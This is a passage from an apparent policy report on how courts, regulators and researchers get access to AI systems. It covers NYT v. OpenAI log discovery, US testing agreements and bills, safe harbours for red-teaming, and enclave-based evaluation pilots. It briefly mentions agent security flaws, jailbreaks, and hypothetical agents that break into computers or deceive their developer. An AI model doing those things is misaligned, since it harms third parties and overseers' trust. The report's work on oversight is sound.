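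In a motion asking the judge to sanction OpenAI, the News Plaintiffs (2026), as the publishers call themselves in court, report nearly a dozen disruptions in the first week. They say OpenAI refused to install some of the software they had supplied in advance and shut down searches that were still running. That November, they told the court that OpenAI's engineers had erased all their programs and search results on one of the machines.

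OpenAI's *Reporting the facts about the New York Times' lawsuit* instead attributes the loss to a change in the machine's setup that the Times had requested. The change wiped the folder structure on a temporary drive, which OpenAI says the Times shouldn't have been using to store its searches. It says no actual data was lost and the Times only had to run the searches again. Storage that the company couldn't alter would have prevented this dispute about the cause.

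The publishers then spent three months negotiating searches that OpenAI would run itself. They got results about nine months after the September hearing. They now assert rights in 10.8 million works, and their experts contend that OpenAI used 6.3 million of them in training, according to PPC Land's *OpenAI and Microsoft ask judge to end 10.8 million article copyright case*.

The Times and the Daily News group treat an article as copied if at least 80% of its three-word sequences appear in the defendants' copy and the two texts share a run of 16 words. A 502-word article contains 500 three-word sequences, so at least 400 would have to match. The publishers remove quotations before comparing, presumably so that two articles quoting the same speech don't count as copies of each other. They want a jury to consider the articles that fall below these thresholds.

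Testing ChatGPT from outside could not have produced this evidence, because a model can train on an article and never repeat it. The publishers also claim that OpenAI intentionally removed copyright notices from their articles during training. OpenAI replies in its *Defendants' Memorandum of Points and Authorities* (2026) that its source code picks out usable text and drops everything else, including some notices. The code alone doesn't show whether the engineers intended to remove the notices.

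### Preserving conversations that users had deleted

The publishers wanted conversation logs to find out how often ChatGPT gives users copied text, which training data doesn't show. OpenAI was deleting some of the logs, including chats that users had chosen to delete. In January 2025 Wang declined to order OpenAI to keep all the logs. She asked instead whether it could separate or anonymise the chats that users wanted deleted.

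In May 2025, Judge Wang ordered OpenAI to preserve and separate all output logs that it would otherwise delete, because the company hadn't said whether it would do so without an order (Wang, 2025, *Order*). The order included logs that users had asked OpenAI to delete and logs that privacy laws might require it to delete. People with no connection to the lawsuit could therefore no longer be sure that deleting a conversation got rid of it. OpenAI fought the order and says it has since restored users' control over their chats.

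OpenAI may not have fully complied with the order. The News Plaintiffs allege that it kept deleting conversations afterward, and that it had earlier deleted billions and compressed tens of billions more into a form that couldn't be searched. Their motion for sanctions relies partly on testimony from an OpenAI employee, much of which is blacked out in the public version. MLex's *OpenAI says news outlets' sanctions motion seeks to 'rewrite history'* (2026) reports that OpenAI accuses the plaintiffs of trying to "rewrite history" and to avoid having to prove their case. No ruling on the motion seems to be public.

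### The order to produce 20 million conversations

The publishers first proposed a sample of 120 million conversations. OpenAI offered 20 million, which the publishers accepted as a first step. The random sample covered December 2022 to November 2024 and excluded business, education and API customers, as Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI to Appeal Ruling to Turn Over ChatGPT User Logs* (2025) reports.

OpenAI then changed its position and proposed to search the sample itself and hand over only the conversations that involved the publishers' works. In its *Memorandum of Law* (2025), OpenAI argued that more than 99.99% of the conversations had nothing to do with the claims, and that the publishers had conceded this. It based the figure on an estimate by the publishers' expert that between 0.001% and 0.006% of the sample would contain relevant outputs, though OpenAI (2025) acknowledges in a letter that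 the publishers were disputing the concession.

Wang ordered OpenAI to produce the whole sample with identifying details removed. She and the Times pointed out that Anthropic had been willing to produce five million conversations in another lawsuit. OpenAI replied that Anthropic's decision set no precedent.

Stein upheld her orders on 5 January 2026 and rejected the plan for OpenAI to run the search, as ABA Journal's *ChatGPT creator must turn over 20M chat logs in copyright litigation* reports. OpenAI had relied on a case about wiretaps, but Stein found that ChatGPT users had a weaker privacy interest than people who had been wiretapped, because they had voluntarily given their conversations to OpenAI, which kept them in the normal course of business. He also noted that OpenAI had cited no case requiring courts to choose the least burdensome form of discovery.

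The ruling was reasonable. If OpenAI had run the search, the publishers would have had to trust its choice of search terms. With only the matching conversations, they also couldn't have calculated how often copying occurs. In September 2026, OpenAI itself used all 20 million conversations, including the "irrelevant" ones, as the denominator in its argument that ChatGPT almost never copies articles.

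In March 2026 Wang ordered OpenAI to produce 88 million more conversations, from before it introduced a filter to block copied text, according to Bloomberg Law's *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President's Diary in IP Suit* (2026). The News Plaintiffs say OpenAI had collected and de-identified 78 million of these by June 2023, and that it concealed this while telling the court it couldn't readily search its logs. In May 2026 OpenAI said the 78 million had been available on the inspection machine for over a year. If so, the plaintiffs had access to the data they were demanding but didn't know what it was.

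### What de-identification removes

De-identification removes or masks details that directly identify someone, such as names, email addresses, phone numbers and account numbers. As with Rotterdam's welfare records, the remaining facts can still identify someone. If a user writes that she is the only vet in a small fishing town, that her business partner drinks, and that she is thinking of leaving him, software can delete her name and the town's, but a neighbour might still recognise her from the rest. People also paste letters, medical results and work documents into ChatGPT, and these can identify people who have never used it.

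More aggressive redaction protects users better but removes evidence. OpenAI used an AI tool to make over 19 billion redactions in the sample it first produced in December 2025. Wang put this at more than a thousand per log and called the data "unusable". OpenAI supplied a version with fewer redactions on 22 January 2026, which the News Plaintiffs say was a week before the end of fact discovery. They complain that it still masked some of their names and web addresses.

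Redaction can also make copying look rarer than it is. If ChatGPT reproduces 29 words of an article and the software masks a name in the middle, two runs of 14 words remain. A search for runs of at least 16 words would miss the passage.

Because de-identification is imperfect, users' privacy also depends on restricting who can read the logs. OpenAI says it provided the logs under tight controls designed to stop the Times from copying or printing conversations that weren't directly relevant. These controls are sensible, but users still have to trust experts and lawyers they don't know.

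### Estimating how often ChatGPT copies articles

OpenAI's expert found 24 conversations with verbatim copying in the sample of 20 million:

24 / 20,000,000 = 0.00012%

or 1.2 per million. With events this rare, random variation in the count is roughly its square root, so the 95% range is

(24 ± 1.96 × √24) / 20,000,000

or about 0.7 to 1.7 per million. If the rate stayed the same, the 120 million conversations that the publishers wanted would have contained about 144 cases. That would have cut the margin of error from about 40% of the estimate to 16%.

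OpenAI keeps tens of billions of logs, according to Data Privacy and Security Insider's *When Chats Become Evidence* (2026). If 1.2 in every million conversations contained copied text, 10 billion conversations would include about 12,000 with copied text.

Staged tests can't provide this estimate, because the tester decides what to ask. Both sides ran them as well, and OpenAI's brief gives these results:

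| Evidence | Amount tested | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Real conversations, searched by OpenAI's expert | 20 million conversations | 24 with verbatim copying |
| OpenAI's prompts about random articles | 710 articles, over 68,000 answers | No copying |
| OpenAI's prompts designed to force copying | 19 articles, over 9,400 prompts | 2.3% of the articles' text on average |
| Publishers' prompts designed to force copying | Over 250 million prompts | Parts of under 2.6% of their articles; under 4.4% of each on average |

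The publishers used non-public models and settings available only through the API, so an ordinary user is unlikely to get the same results from their prompts. The publishers' results are still useful evidence that the models had memorised some articles.

According to OpenAI, the publishers' own experts found similarly low rates in real conversations, from 0.000002% to 0.00011%. The lowest rate is one conversation in 50 million, so the expert who found it presumably searched more than the 20 million conversations. Agreement between experts hired by opposing sides makes it more credible that long verbatim copying was rare, though OpenAI is the party reporting this agreement.

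Logs also show the context of each alleged instance of copying. The parties' opening expert reports contained 68 such instances, drawn from 108 million conversations. OpenAI's expert concluded that the source would have been obvious to the user in 63 of the 68. The publishers might disagree, but nobody could assess that conclusion without seeing the conversations.

None of these figures is quite a violation rate. The longest verbatim passages that OpenAI cites were 29 and 43 words long, and a court could find that copying so little was fair use. A search for exact matches also misses close paraphrases, some of which could infringe copyright.

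### Which conversations the sample missed

The News Plaintiffs say that OpenAI replaced about a tenth of the conversations chosen for the sample. OpenAI had deleted over a million of them, and a processing error affected another 731,402.

This could have biased the estimate, but probably not enough to make copying common. If 2 million conversations were missing and contained copied text ten times as often as the rest, they would have included about 24 cases, raising the overall rate from 1.2 to about 2.3 per million.

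Conversations that OpenAI deleted before the sampling are a harder problem, because nobody can tell how they differed from the ones it kept. For example, someone who used ChatGPT to get around a paywall might have been more likely to delete the chat.

The publishers also argue that the replacements left too few conversations in which ChatGPT fetched web pages to answer a question. Those conversations matter because the law may treat copying a page that ChatGPT has just fetched differently from repeating an article it memorised in training. The Wikimedia Foundation, which has asked to file a brief supporting neither side, argues that training was likely fair use, but that fetching web pages and reproducing them in answers likely isn't.

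The sample also ends in November 2024, so it provides little evidence about how ChatGPT behaves now.

The publishers want Wang and Stein to bar OpenAI from relying on the sample and, as a penalty, to find that the logs contain or would have contained "substantial and systematic" copying. US courts can treat a fact as established when a party has withheld or destroyed evidence about it. Such a finding would decide part of the case, but it wouldn't measure how often ChatGPT copied articles. The publishers have put their claims about ChatGPT's outputs on hold until the court rules on the motion.

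### Litigation as an access regime

Discovery can produce evidence that no model evaluation could. Besides the training data and logs, Wang ordered OpenAI to produce parts of its president's journal. *Unsealed OpenAI emails bolster NYT copyright case* (Abu-Fadel, 2026) reports that documents unsealed in September 2026 include a message in which Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, described AI products as "largely substitutive" for publishers' work. The message is relevant to whether ChatGPT harms the market for news, one of the factors in fair use, and to what OpenAI's managers believed.

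A judge can also test a company's claims about what is technically possible. The publishers questioned OpenAI's witness about its search tools, and when he was badly prepared, Wang ordered him to testify again. A researcher usually has to accept what the company says.

But the publishers received a usable sample only 25 months after the Times sued. By July 2026, they had counted at least 14 motions, 11 hearings and six court-ordered settlement conferences about these disputes. OpenAI says it has spent millions of dollars on discovery. Few photographers or job applicants could afford such a case alone. A class action can spread the cost, and authors are bringing one against OpenAI in the same combined litigation.

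A claimant also needs a plausible case before discovery. The Times could attach examples of ChatGPT reproducing its articles to its complaint, but a job applicant who doesn't know that software rejected her would have no such evidence.

Claimants also have to disclose records. OpenAI and Microsoft asked for more than 80,000 logs from an AI tool that the Times uses internally, to show that people use OpenAI's models without infringing copyright (Bloomberg Law, *OpenAI, Microsoft Push for Records on Times' Use of ChatGPT Tool*, 2025). The publishers called that request disproportionate while demanding 20 million conversations from OpenAI. Their position is slightly awkward, although the two requests raise different questions of relevance.

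The public sees only part of the evidence. OpenAI's main brief opposing the publishers in October 2026 is under seal, though a redacted version is available (PayAuthors, *OpenAI opposes the news publishers' summary-judgment motion*, 2026). Courts do unseal some documents, but outside researchers can't search the 20 million conversations to check either side's count or to study other legal questions, such as how often ChatGPT gives people unlawful advice about firing a pregnant employee. The publishers' experts have the data, but theirs is a copyright case, and protective orders generally forbid using the evidence for anything else.

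## United States testing agreements, proposed powers and protection for researchers

Unlike the European Commission, no US regulator has a general power to inspect AI models. Courts can order a company to hand over evidence, and agencies can demand records when they enforce particular laws. In September 2025, for example, the Federal Trade Commission ordered seven companies to explain how they check whether their companion chatbots harm children. But the government can normally test a frontier model (one of the most capable models) only if its developer agrees. Independent researchers mostly depend on ordinary customer accounts, which the company can close.

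### Testing agreements with the government

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department's National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), tests frontier models for the US government. OpenAI and Anthropic signed the first agreements in August 2024, and NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* announced new ones with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI in May 2026. The agreements cover testing before and after release. By then CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of models that the developers hadn't released.

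Developers often give CAISI versions of a model with reduced or no safeguards. Experts from other agencies can take part, and some testing can happen in classified facilities. Testing without safeguards suits national security purposes, but it provides little evidence of whether a deployed product complies with the law.

Cooperation can get security flaws fixed quickly. In 2025 OpenAI reported that CAISI had found two in ChatGPT Agent, a version of ChatGPT that operates a web browser. Combined with another attack, they would have let an intruder take over a user's session about half the time. OpenAI said it fixed them within one business day. A regulator that had to issue a formal decision first would probably have taken longer.

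The public learns very little from these tests. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) notes that the agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic did not provide for public transparency about the tests or cover all frontier companies. CAISI has published a few detailed evaluations, including one of the Chinese company DeepSeek's models in 2025. Anyone can download those models, so CAISI didn't need DeepSeek's consent to test them or publish the results.

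Confidentiality is part of the agreements, since a developer is more likely to share an unreleased model if bad results won't appear in the news. But a job applicant or a photographer can't use a result that CAISI keeps to itself. NIST's announcement also doesn't mention usage logs, training data or the system prompts of deployed products, which a legal investigation would usually need.

### What California and New York require

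California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, took effect in January 2026. Its main duties fall on companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue that have trained a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations. They must:

- publish a framework explaining how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks
- publish a report with each new frontier model, summarising their risk assessments and how far outside evaluators were involved
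- send the state's emergency services office summaries of the risks from using models internally
- report critical safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if somebody is in imminent danger of death or serious injury

The state's attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation. The law also protects certain employees who report dangers. This protection could matter a lot, since the public learned about Facebook's emoji weights from a whistleblower.

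New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025, and the legislature then amended it to resemble SB 53. The act, due to take effect on 1 January 2027, gives companies 72 hours to report an incident and creates an oversight office in the state's Department of Financial Services. Illinois has since enacted its own law on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting, according to the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026).

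SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk includes a version of legal alignment. It covers an AI system that, without meaningful human oversight, does something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it. Kolt and colleagues treat violations by AI systems in the same way. But the threshold is more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. If a coding agent used photographs that would have cost $500 each to license, it would have to take over two million of them in one incident to pass $1 billion. The list of crimes also leaves out copyright infringement and rejecting applicants because of their age.

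Incident reporting also has gaps. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* explains that the state laws' definition of a critical safety incident requires actual harm, such as injury or property loss, except in some cases where a model deceives its developer. If an AI agent breaks into another organisation's computers but damages nothing, the developer may not have to report the break-in.

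These laws require companies to disclose information but don't create rights of access. A company has to publish a summary of the tests it chose to run, and it can redact trade secrets. If it never tested for discrimination, it has no results on that to disclose. Readers who doubt the summary can't rerun the tests.

*Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, describes SB 53 as trusting companies to manage risks while empowering government bodies to check their claims. This description slightly overstates the state's powers. The state receives documents, and the attorney general can investigate a suspected violation, but SB 53 gives no official a right to test a model. The report does argue that California needs to strengthen its system of evaluation and assessment. It also presents the law as a way to produce evidence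 for later policies, a more modest aim that SB 53 may well achieve.

### The executive order and licensing in practice

The executive order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026), which President Trump signed in June, told agencies to design a "voluntary framework" for testing frontier models. The National Security Agency decides which models qualify, using a classified benchmark of their ability to carry out cyberattacks. A developer can then give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to other "trusted partners", such as companies that run critical infrastructure. The public release may come later.

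The order states that nothing in this part authorises a mandatory licence for releasing a model. But the law firm Ropes & Gray pointed out in *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026) that the order sets up a lot of process for a voluntary scheme, including the classified benchmarks and the review window.

Ten days after the order, the Commerce Department applied export controls to Anthropic's two most capable models. The Brennan Center (2026) describes the measure as a "chaotic federal ban on foreigners" using Claude Fable 5, the publicly available model of the two. Anthropic withdrew both models and restored them on 1 July. On 26 June, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to only a small group of partners, saying the government had asked it to. Axios reported on 8 July that the administration had approved a broad release.

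Conner (2026) argues in *The Many Open Questions*, an article for the legal publication Lawfare, that this amounts to licensing in practice. His *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026), published by the Center for American Progress, makes the case at length. No single step creates a licence, he says, but a company that has seen the government force a competitor's model off the market will find it hard to refuse a "voluntary" review. Conner also objects to the secrecy. The administration reportedly finished the framework in early August but declined to publish it, so outsiders don't know which models it covers or what standard a model has to meet.

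The argument is fairly convincing about the companies' incentives but less so about the law. The order did not legally prevent OpenAI from releasing GPT-5.6 without approval, and the delay lasted 12 days. Conner himself accepts that the action against Anthropic's more capable model, Mythos, may have been legitimate. No developer seems to have tested the system by openly refusing to take part.

An actual licensing law would at least set out what a company had to prove and give it a right to appeal. It could also set rules for handling the evidence. Under the order, access is subject to confidentiality and nondisclosure requirements and limits on use. The Congressional Research Service thinks participating companies could face probing questions about their training data and test results. But if an official checking a model's hacking abilities found signs of unlawful discrimination, the limits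 on use might prevent the official from sharing that evidence with the agency that enforces employment law.

Conner also asks whether the framework prevents companies from sharing models with foreign governments. Such a restriction would affect the UK AI Security Institute, which also tests US companies' models, so a secret US agreement could reduce outside scrutiny as well as add to it.

More of this pressure seems likely. The White House's SI Force has given frontier developers until 31 December 2026 to hire external safety auditors, according to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026). Congress has passed no law requiring such audits.

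### Three proposals in Congress

Three proposals in Congress would put access on a legal footing. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations of advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones. They differ in who does the testing and what standard a model has to meet:

| | FRONTIER Act, revised | MONITOR Act | SAFE AI Act, draft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main sponsors | Rep. Lori Trahan | Sen. Adam Schiff | Reps. Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy |
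| Who evaluates | Independent verification organisations | Independent verification organisations | Government evaluators working inside the company |
| Approval or testing | No general licence for release | Approval required before release | Testing before internal or external deployment |
| Safety standards | No binding federal standards | Conditions for a licence | Set by the government |

The SAFE AI Act would provide by far the deepest access. Government evaluators inside a company could examine models that the company uses only for its own research, which the EU's rules might not cover. They would also be better placed than a visiting auditor to notice if the company changed a model after testing. The draft would also let CAISI limit how fast a company increases its models' capabilities.

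The other two bills rely on private verifiers. The FRONTIER Act grew out of an earlier draft, the Great American AI Act. The American Action Forum's *Breaking Down the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act* explains that licensed verifiers under that draft would have checked whether companies followed their own safety frameworks and whether their safeguards were adequate. The first check resembles New York City's bias audits in that a company that promises little has little to comply with.

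None of the three proposals is mainly about whether AI systems obey the law. The July version of the FRONTIER Act, posted on the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's page *The FRONTIER Act* (2026), comes closest in its wording. Like SB 53, it lists murder, assault, extortion and theft in its definition of catastrophic risk. It excludes lawful activity by the federal government. That definition would give a verifier a reason to test whether an agent steals money on a huge scale, but not whether it copies photographs or turns down older applicants.

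The SAFE AI Act could provide evidence about ordinary legal violations less directly, because it would make developers liable for unintended actions that their models take against third parties. Someone whose files an agent deleted could sue the developer and demand the logs in discovery, if they knew an agent was responsible and could afford a lawyer.

### Arguments about the bills

Supporters of private verifiers argue that AI changes too quickly for fixed rules. Andrew Freedman of Fathom, an organisation that promotes independent verification, made this argument in a statement that Capitol Releases published with the July bill. He wants a competitive market of verifiers who are accountable for real-world outcomes. CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models* reports that OpenAI has also endorsed required third-party reviews.

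Competition between verifiers could make audits better or worse, depending on whom they have to satisfy. If developers choose and pay their verifiers, the verifiers compete to please developers, as some of New York's hiring auditors appear to have done. Verifiers have more reason to be thorough if the regulator assigns them and can remove their licences.

Government evaluators don't need repeat business from the companies, but the government has to hire enough of them. The government also has its own interests, so an administration that buys AI for the military or is in a dispute with a developer isn't always a neutral examiner. Schiff argued for "truly independent monitors" inside AI companies in *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands* (2026), although his bill leaves testing to outside organisations.

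The most serious objection to the earlier draft concerned state law. Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, called the draft the best federal framework for frontier AI safety yet proposed, but thought it would do more harm than good as written because it overrode so many state AI laws. According to the Foundation for American Innovation's *The FRONTIER Act Is Congress's Best*, the July FRONTIER Act still took precedence over new state laws on audits, incident reports and risk disclosures for frontier models. The objection is now much weaker, since Hashim and colleagues report that none of the three current proposals overrides stronger state laws.

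The Commerce Secretary could issue emergency orders to halt a model almost as soon as the SAFE AI Act passed, but most of the Act's other measures would not start until 18 months later. Bills that haven't passed when the current Congress ends in January 2027 will lapse, and Schiff introduced the MONITOR Act a month before that, on 3 December 2026. Even if the new Congress enacted the SAFE AI Act on its first day, government evaluators probably wouldn't start work before July 2028.

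### Constitutional objections

A US access law would also have to survive constitutional challenges. The objections would depend on whether the law makes a company publish something, let inspectors in or wait for permission.

Requiring developers to publish information about their models raises First Amendment issues, because the amendment limits the government's power to compel speech. Courts usually let the government require companies to state plain facts about a product, such as its ingredients. They are more suspicious when a company has to express a view on a controversial subject. In 2024 a federal appeals court blocked parts of a California law that made social media companies report how they defined and handled categories such as hate speech. A developer could argue that having to report publicly on whether its model is "biased" is similar. It would have a weaker argument against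 having to publish how many people in each group applied and how many its tool selected.

The Fourth Amendment, which forbids unreasonable searches, could limit inspections of AI companies. In *City of Los Angeles v. Patel* (2015), the Supreme Court struck down a rule that let police inspect hotel guest registers on demand, because hotels had no chance to object before a neutral decision-maker first. Closely regulated industries are an exception, but the Court said it had recognised only four, including mining and firearms dealing. AI development almost certainly isn't one yet. Congress could reduce the risk of a court striking down an inspection law by letting companies challenge a demand in court before complying, though this would cause some delay.

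Trade secrets are a form of property, so forcing a company to reveal them can require compensation under the Fifth Amendment. In *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984), the Supreme Court held that this protection could cover data a pesticide company had given a regulator under a promise of confidentiality. xAI made both trade secret and free speech arguments when it sued California in December 2025 over a separate law that requires developers to publish summaries of their training data.

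A licence also raises the problem of prior restraint, where the government stops speech before it happens. Whether a model's release counts as speech is unsettled. A law with clear criteria, a short deadline and quick court review would be much more likely to survive a legal challenge than an unpublished framework.

Together, these objections favour confidential access for a regulator over publication. Confidential access would protect companies, but it would leave researchers and people harmed by AI systems with about as little information as they get under the CAISI agreements.

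### How companies deter uninvited tests

Researchers who can't get permission can still test public products, but they take some risk. In late 2023 Reid Southen, a film artist, found that the image generator Midjourney produced near-copies of film stills. Midjourney banned him after he posted the results, then banned two more accounts he opened to continue testing, as he and Gary Marcus describe in *Generative AI Has a Visual Plagiarism Problem* (2024). The legal question he was investigating reached court in 2025, when Disney and Universal sued Midjourney over images of their characters.

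A ban also weakens the statistics. By the rule of three, 60 tests without a violation are compatible with a true violation rate of up to

3 / 60 = 5%

If the company suspends the researcher's account at that point, she can't reach the 3,000 tests that would reduce the figure to 0.1%. This could happen even if the company doesn't suspect her of anything, because automated systems that look for misuse may react to thousands of similar requests, and some companies' terms forbid collecting answers automatically.

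A company can sue users for breaking its terms of service, as well as ban them. When the New York Times sued OpenAI, OpenAI told the court that the newspaper had paid someone to "hack" its products, meaning that they used prompts designed to make ChatGPT repeat articles. The Times could afford to contest the accusation, but a graduate student who received a similar one by letter might stop the research.

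X sued the Center for Countering Digital Hate in 2023, partly for breach of contract, after the group scraped posts for its research on hate speech. A federal judge dismissed the case in March 2024, concluding that X was trying to punish the group for its speech. X appealed. The European Commission later decided that X can't use its terms to forbid qualified researchers from scraping public data, but that decision applies only under EU law.

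### Computer-misuse and copyright law

The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act makes it a crime to access a computer without authorisation, or to exceed the access one has. For years researchers worried that breaking a website's terms of service might violate the Act. In *Sandvig v. Barr*, academics wanted to create fake profiles on job websites to test whether the sites' algorithms discriminated by race or sex. A federal court ruled in 2020 that breaking a consumer website's terms for this purpose wouldn't violate the Act. The following year, the Supreme Court read the Act narrowly in *Van Buren v. United States*, holding that someone who is allowed to open a file doesn't break this law by using the file for a forbidden purpose.

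These decisions make prosecution for ordinary prompting unlikely. They protect researchers less if they get around a technical barrier, for example by opening a new account after a ban. Under the Justice Department's 2022 policy, prosecutors should not charge people for good-faith security research, but a test of whether a chatbot discriminates doesn't clearly qualify, because the policy is about finding security flaws. The policy also doesn't stop companies from suing.

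Researchers also face a risk under Section 1201 of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act, which forbids bypassing technical measures that control access to copyrighted works, including software. A company could argue that its login system and safety filters are such measures, and that a "jailbreak" (a prompt written to defeat a model's safeguards) bypasses them. It isn't clear that a court would agree.

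Every three years the Librarian of Congress decides on exemptions from this rule. One exemption already covers good-faith security research. In the 2024 round, petitioners asked for another to protect research into bias and other harmful behaviour in generative AI. The Justice Department's computer crime section wrote in support of protecting this research.

The Librarian refused the exemption in October 2024, on the recommendation of the Register of Copyrights. The Register accepted that the research was important. But she concluded that an exemption wouldn't solve the problems researchers described, such as account suspensions, because these came mainly from companies' control over their own platforms and not from Section 1201. This is a fair point, since permission to bypass a digital lock doesn't oblige Midjourney to reopen a researcher's account. But the refusal left these researchers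 without the certainty that security researchers have. The next round of exemptions is due in October 2027.

### The proposal for a safe harbour

Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues proposed a more direct solution in *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (2024). Red teaming means deliberately attacking a system to find its weaknesses. The researchers asked AI companies to make two promises.

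The first is a legal safe harbour, in which a company would promise not to sue people who test its systems in good faith and follow reasonable rules, such as reporting serious flaws before publishing them and protecting users' privacy. A court could decide afterwards whether a researcher had followed the rules, so the company alone wouldn't define good faith.

The second is a technical safe harbour, which protects researchers' accounts. A company could let universities or other trusted organisations vouch for researchers, or at least give suspended researchers a fair and transparent appeal. Longpre and colleagues wanted this because a promise not to sue does little to help a researcher whose account has been suspended. They also warned that companies favour researchers they like in their own access programmes.

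The main argument against the proposal is that a company can't easily tell a researcher from a criminal. Two users might send the same request for instructions to make a poison, and both might claim to be studying safety. Vetting by a university solves some of this problem, but it excludes people like Southen, who had no institution supporting him. The problem is much smaller for many legal questions. For example, asking an agent to choose a banner for a hiking website isn't dangerous, whoever does it. The difficult cases are tests that require the harmful output, such as a sexualised picture of a real person.

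### Protection that companies have adopted

Many large developers now promise, under certain conditions, not to sue people who report security flaws. These promises often don't cover researchers who study discrimination or copyright, because problems in those areas aren't security flaws in the usual sense.

In January 2026 HackerOne, a company that connects businesses with security researchers, published a standard promise for AI testing, the Good Faith AI Research Safe Harbor. A business that adopts it agrees to treat good-faith AI research as authorised, not to take legal action over it, and to waive terms of service that conflict with it. The promise covers only systems that the business controls, so an employer could protect someone testing its recruitment chatbot but couldn't waive the terms of the developer whose model the chatbot uses.

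The non-retaliation promise in the EU's code of practice concerns systemic risk, so it might not protect a researcher who tests for copyright infringement.

Private promises also can't change criminal law. In the US, a researcher who got Grok to produce sexual images of children to measure how often it complied could be committing a serious crime, even if X had given her permission. Only legislation could allow such tests. This is one reason it was more practical to study the problem by counting images that other users had already posted, although researchers still have to be careful about what they keep.

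A statutory safe harbour would solve some of these problems, because it could bind every company and cover research into any kind of legal violation. But it would only remove a penalty for testing systems. If Congress protected every good-faith test of hiring software, the researchers in *Sandvig* could create their fake profiles without worrying about a lawsuit. Many hiring tools have no public interface, though, so the researchers would have to send applications to real employers. They could compare the replies, but couldn't see the scores, the employer's cut-off or how the software had treated the thousands of real applicants.

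## Testing a model without handing it over

Outsiders who want to see a hiring tool's scores need the vendor's cooperation, and vendors often object that access would expose trade secrets, model weights or users' data. Evaluators also need to keep their test questions secret, because a developer that sees them can train its next model to pass. Two technologies could help with both problems. A secure enclave is a protected part of a computer where one side's model can answer the other side's questions in private. A zero-knowledge proof shows that an answer is correct without revealing the data behind it. Enclaves now work for at least one commercial chatbot model, while zero-knowledge audits of training data are still practical only for small models.

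### How an enclave works

A cloud company could in theory read everything on the computers it rents out, or run a different program from the one a customer asked for. An enclave makes both much harder. Its chip encrypts everything in memory with a temporary key, which the chip creates when the enclave starts and destroys when the enclave stops.

The chip also holds a secret signing key derived from numbers the manufacturer burned into it. It uses this key to produce an attestation, which is a signed statement containing a hash of the software it is running. A hash is a short code that changes completely if anyone alters even one character of the software. An auditor can compare the hash with that of the program she reviewed, and withhold her test questions if the two differ.

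Using an enclave still requires trust. *Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026) explains that the cloud company and the chip manufacturer could still defeat the protection by working together. Encrypting the memory also achieves nothing if the software inside the enclave lets an administrator log in remotely or copies the questions to another server.

### The Gemini pilot

In August 2026 Google DeepMind announced tests of Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, one of its lighter models, inside an enclave. AVERI, a nonprofit that works on AI auditing, tested the model with questions from a reserve set that no model had processed before. The questions came from AILuminate, a safety benchmark run by the consortium MLCommons, and covered subjects such as cyberattacks, hate speech and self-harm. Singapore's AI Safety Institute ran a separate test with its own questions about harmful content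 in Singapore. Both tests used PySyft, software from the nonprofit OpenMined that coordinates the model's owner and the tester.

The procedure has seven steps:

1. The developer prepares its model and the evaluator prepares its questions.
2. One of them starts an enclave on a rented computer. That party can switch the enclave off but gets no other privileges.
3. Each side asks for an attestation and checks it.
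4. If necessary, they exchange mock versions of the model and questions, so that each can write code that works with the other's.
5. The developer sends in the weights and the code that runs the model, and the evaluator sends in the questions and the code for the test, all over encrypted connections.
6. Each side reviews and approves the other's code. Either can black out secret parts, and PySyft's companion software checks that those parts use only permitted operations, none of which can send data out.
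7. The enclave runs the test and sends the result to whoever the two sides agreed should get it.

In the AILuminate test, AVERI decrypted Gemini's answers and its staff judged them.

Google couldn't fully carry out the sixth step. Gemini depends on proprietary code that would have taken too much work to replace, so nobody outside Google could inspect all the code. AVERI knew about this limitation and accepted it. Google's own services also signed and verified the attestation report, and outsiders couldn't rebuild the enclave's operating system to confirm its hash.

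Isaac, Messing and Lum (2026) write in *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* that Google cannot see the evaluator's prompts. That is probably true, but Google owned the model, ran the cloud and helped verify the enclave, so AVERI still had to trust Google to some extent. Even so, the arrangement is clearly better than a promise not to record the prompts. It could also help the European Commission, whose evaluators would otherwise have to trust that a developer had switched off its logging.

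### What it cost and what remained impractical

Trask and colleagues didn't publish Gemini's scores or the cost of the tests. They also didn't measure how much using an enclave slows things down, but cite a figure of under 5% from Nvidia, which makes the chip. Good Ventures lists a grant of $10.9 million over two years for OpenMined's work on enclaves and frontier models. The grant pays for developing the technology, so it is a poor guide to the price of a single audit.

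An earlier pilot gives a better idea of how long this takes. *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation*, by Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues, describes OpenMined's work with Anthropic and the UK AI Safety Institute in 2024. GPT-2, an old model that anyone can download, stood in for Anthropic's secret models, and five rows of a public biology dataset stood in for the institute's secret questions. With everyone on the same call, the process took 28 minutes and 3 seconds. Moving the files, running the test and returning the results took 1 minute and 11 seconds of that, and people spent the rest agreeing on what to run. Legal agreements and code review were still the main bottleneck in 2026.

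Larger models are another difficulty. The Gemini pilot used one Nvidia H100 chip with 80 gigabytes of memory. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, would need at least

1,000 / 80 = 12.5

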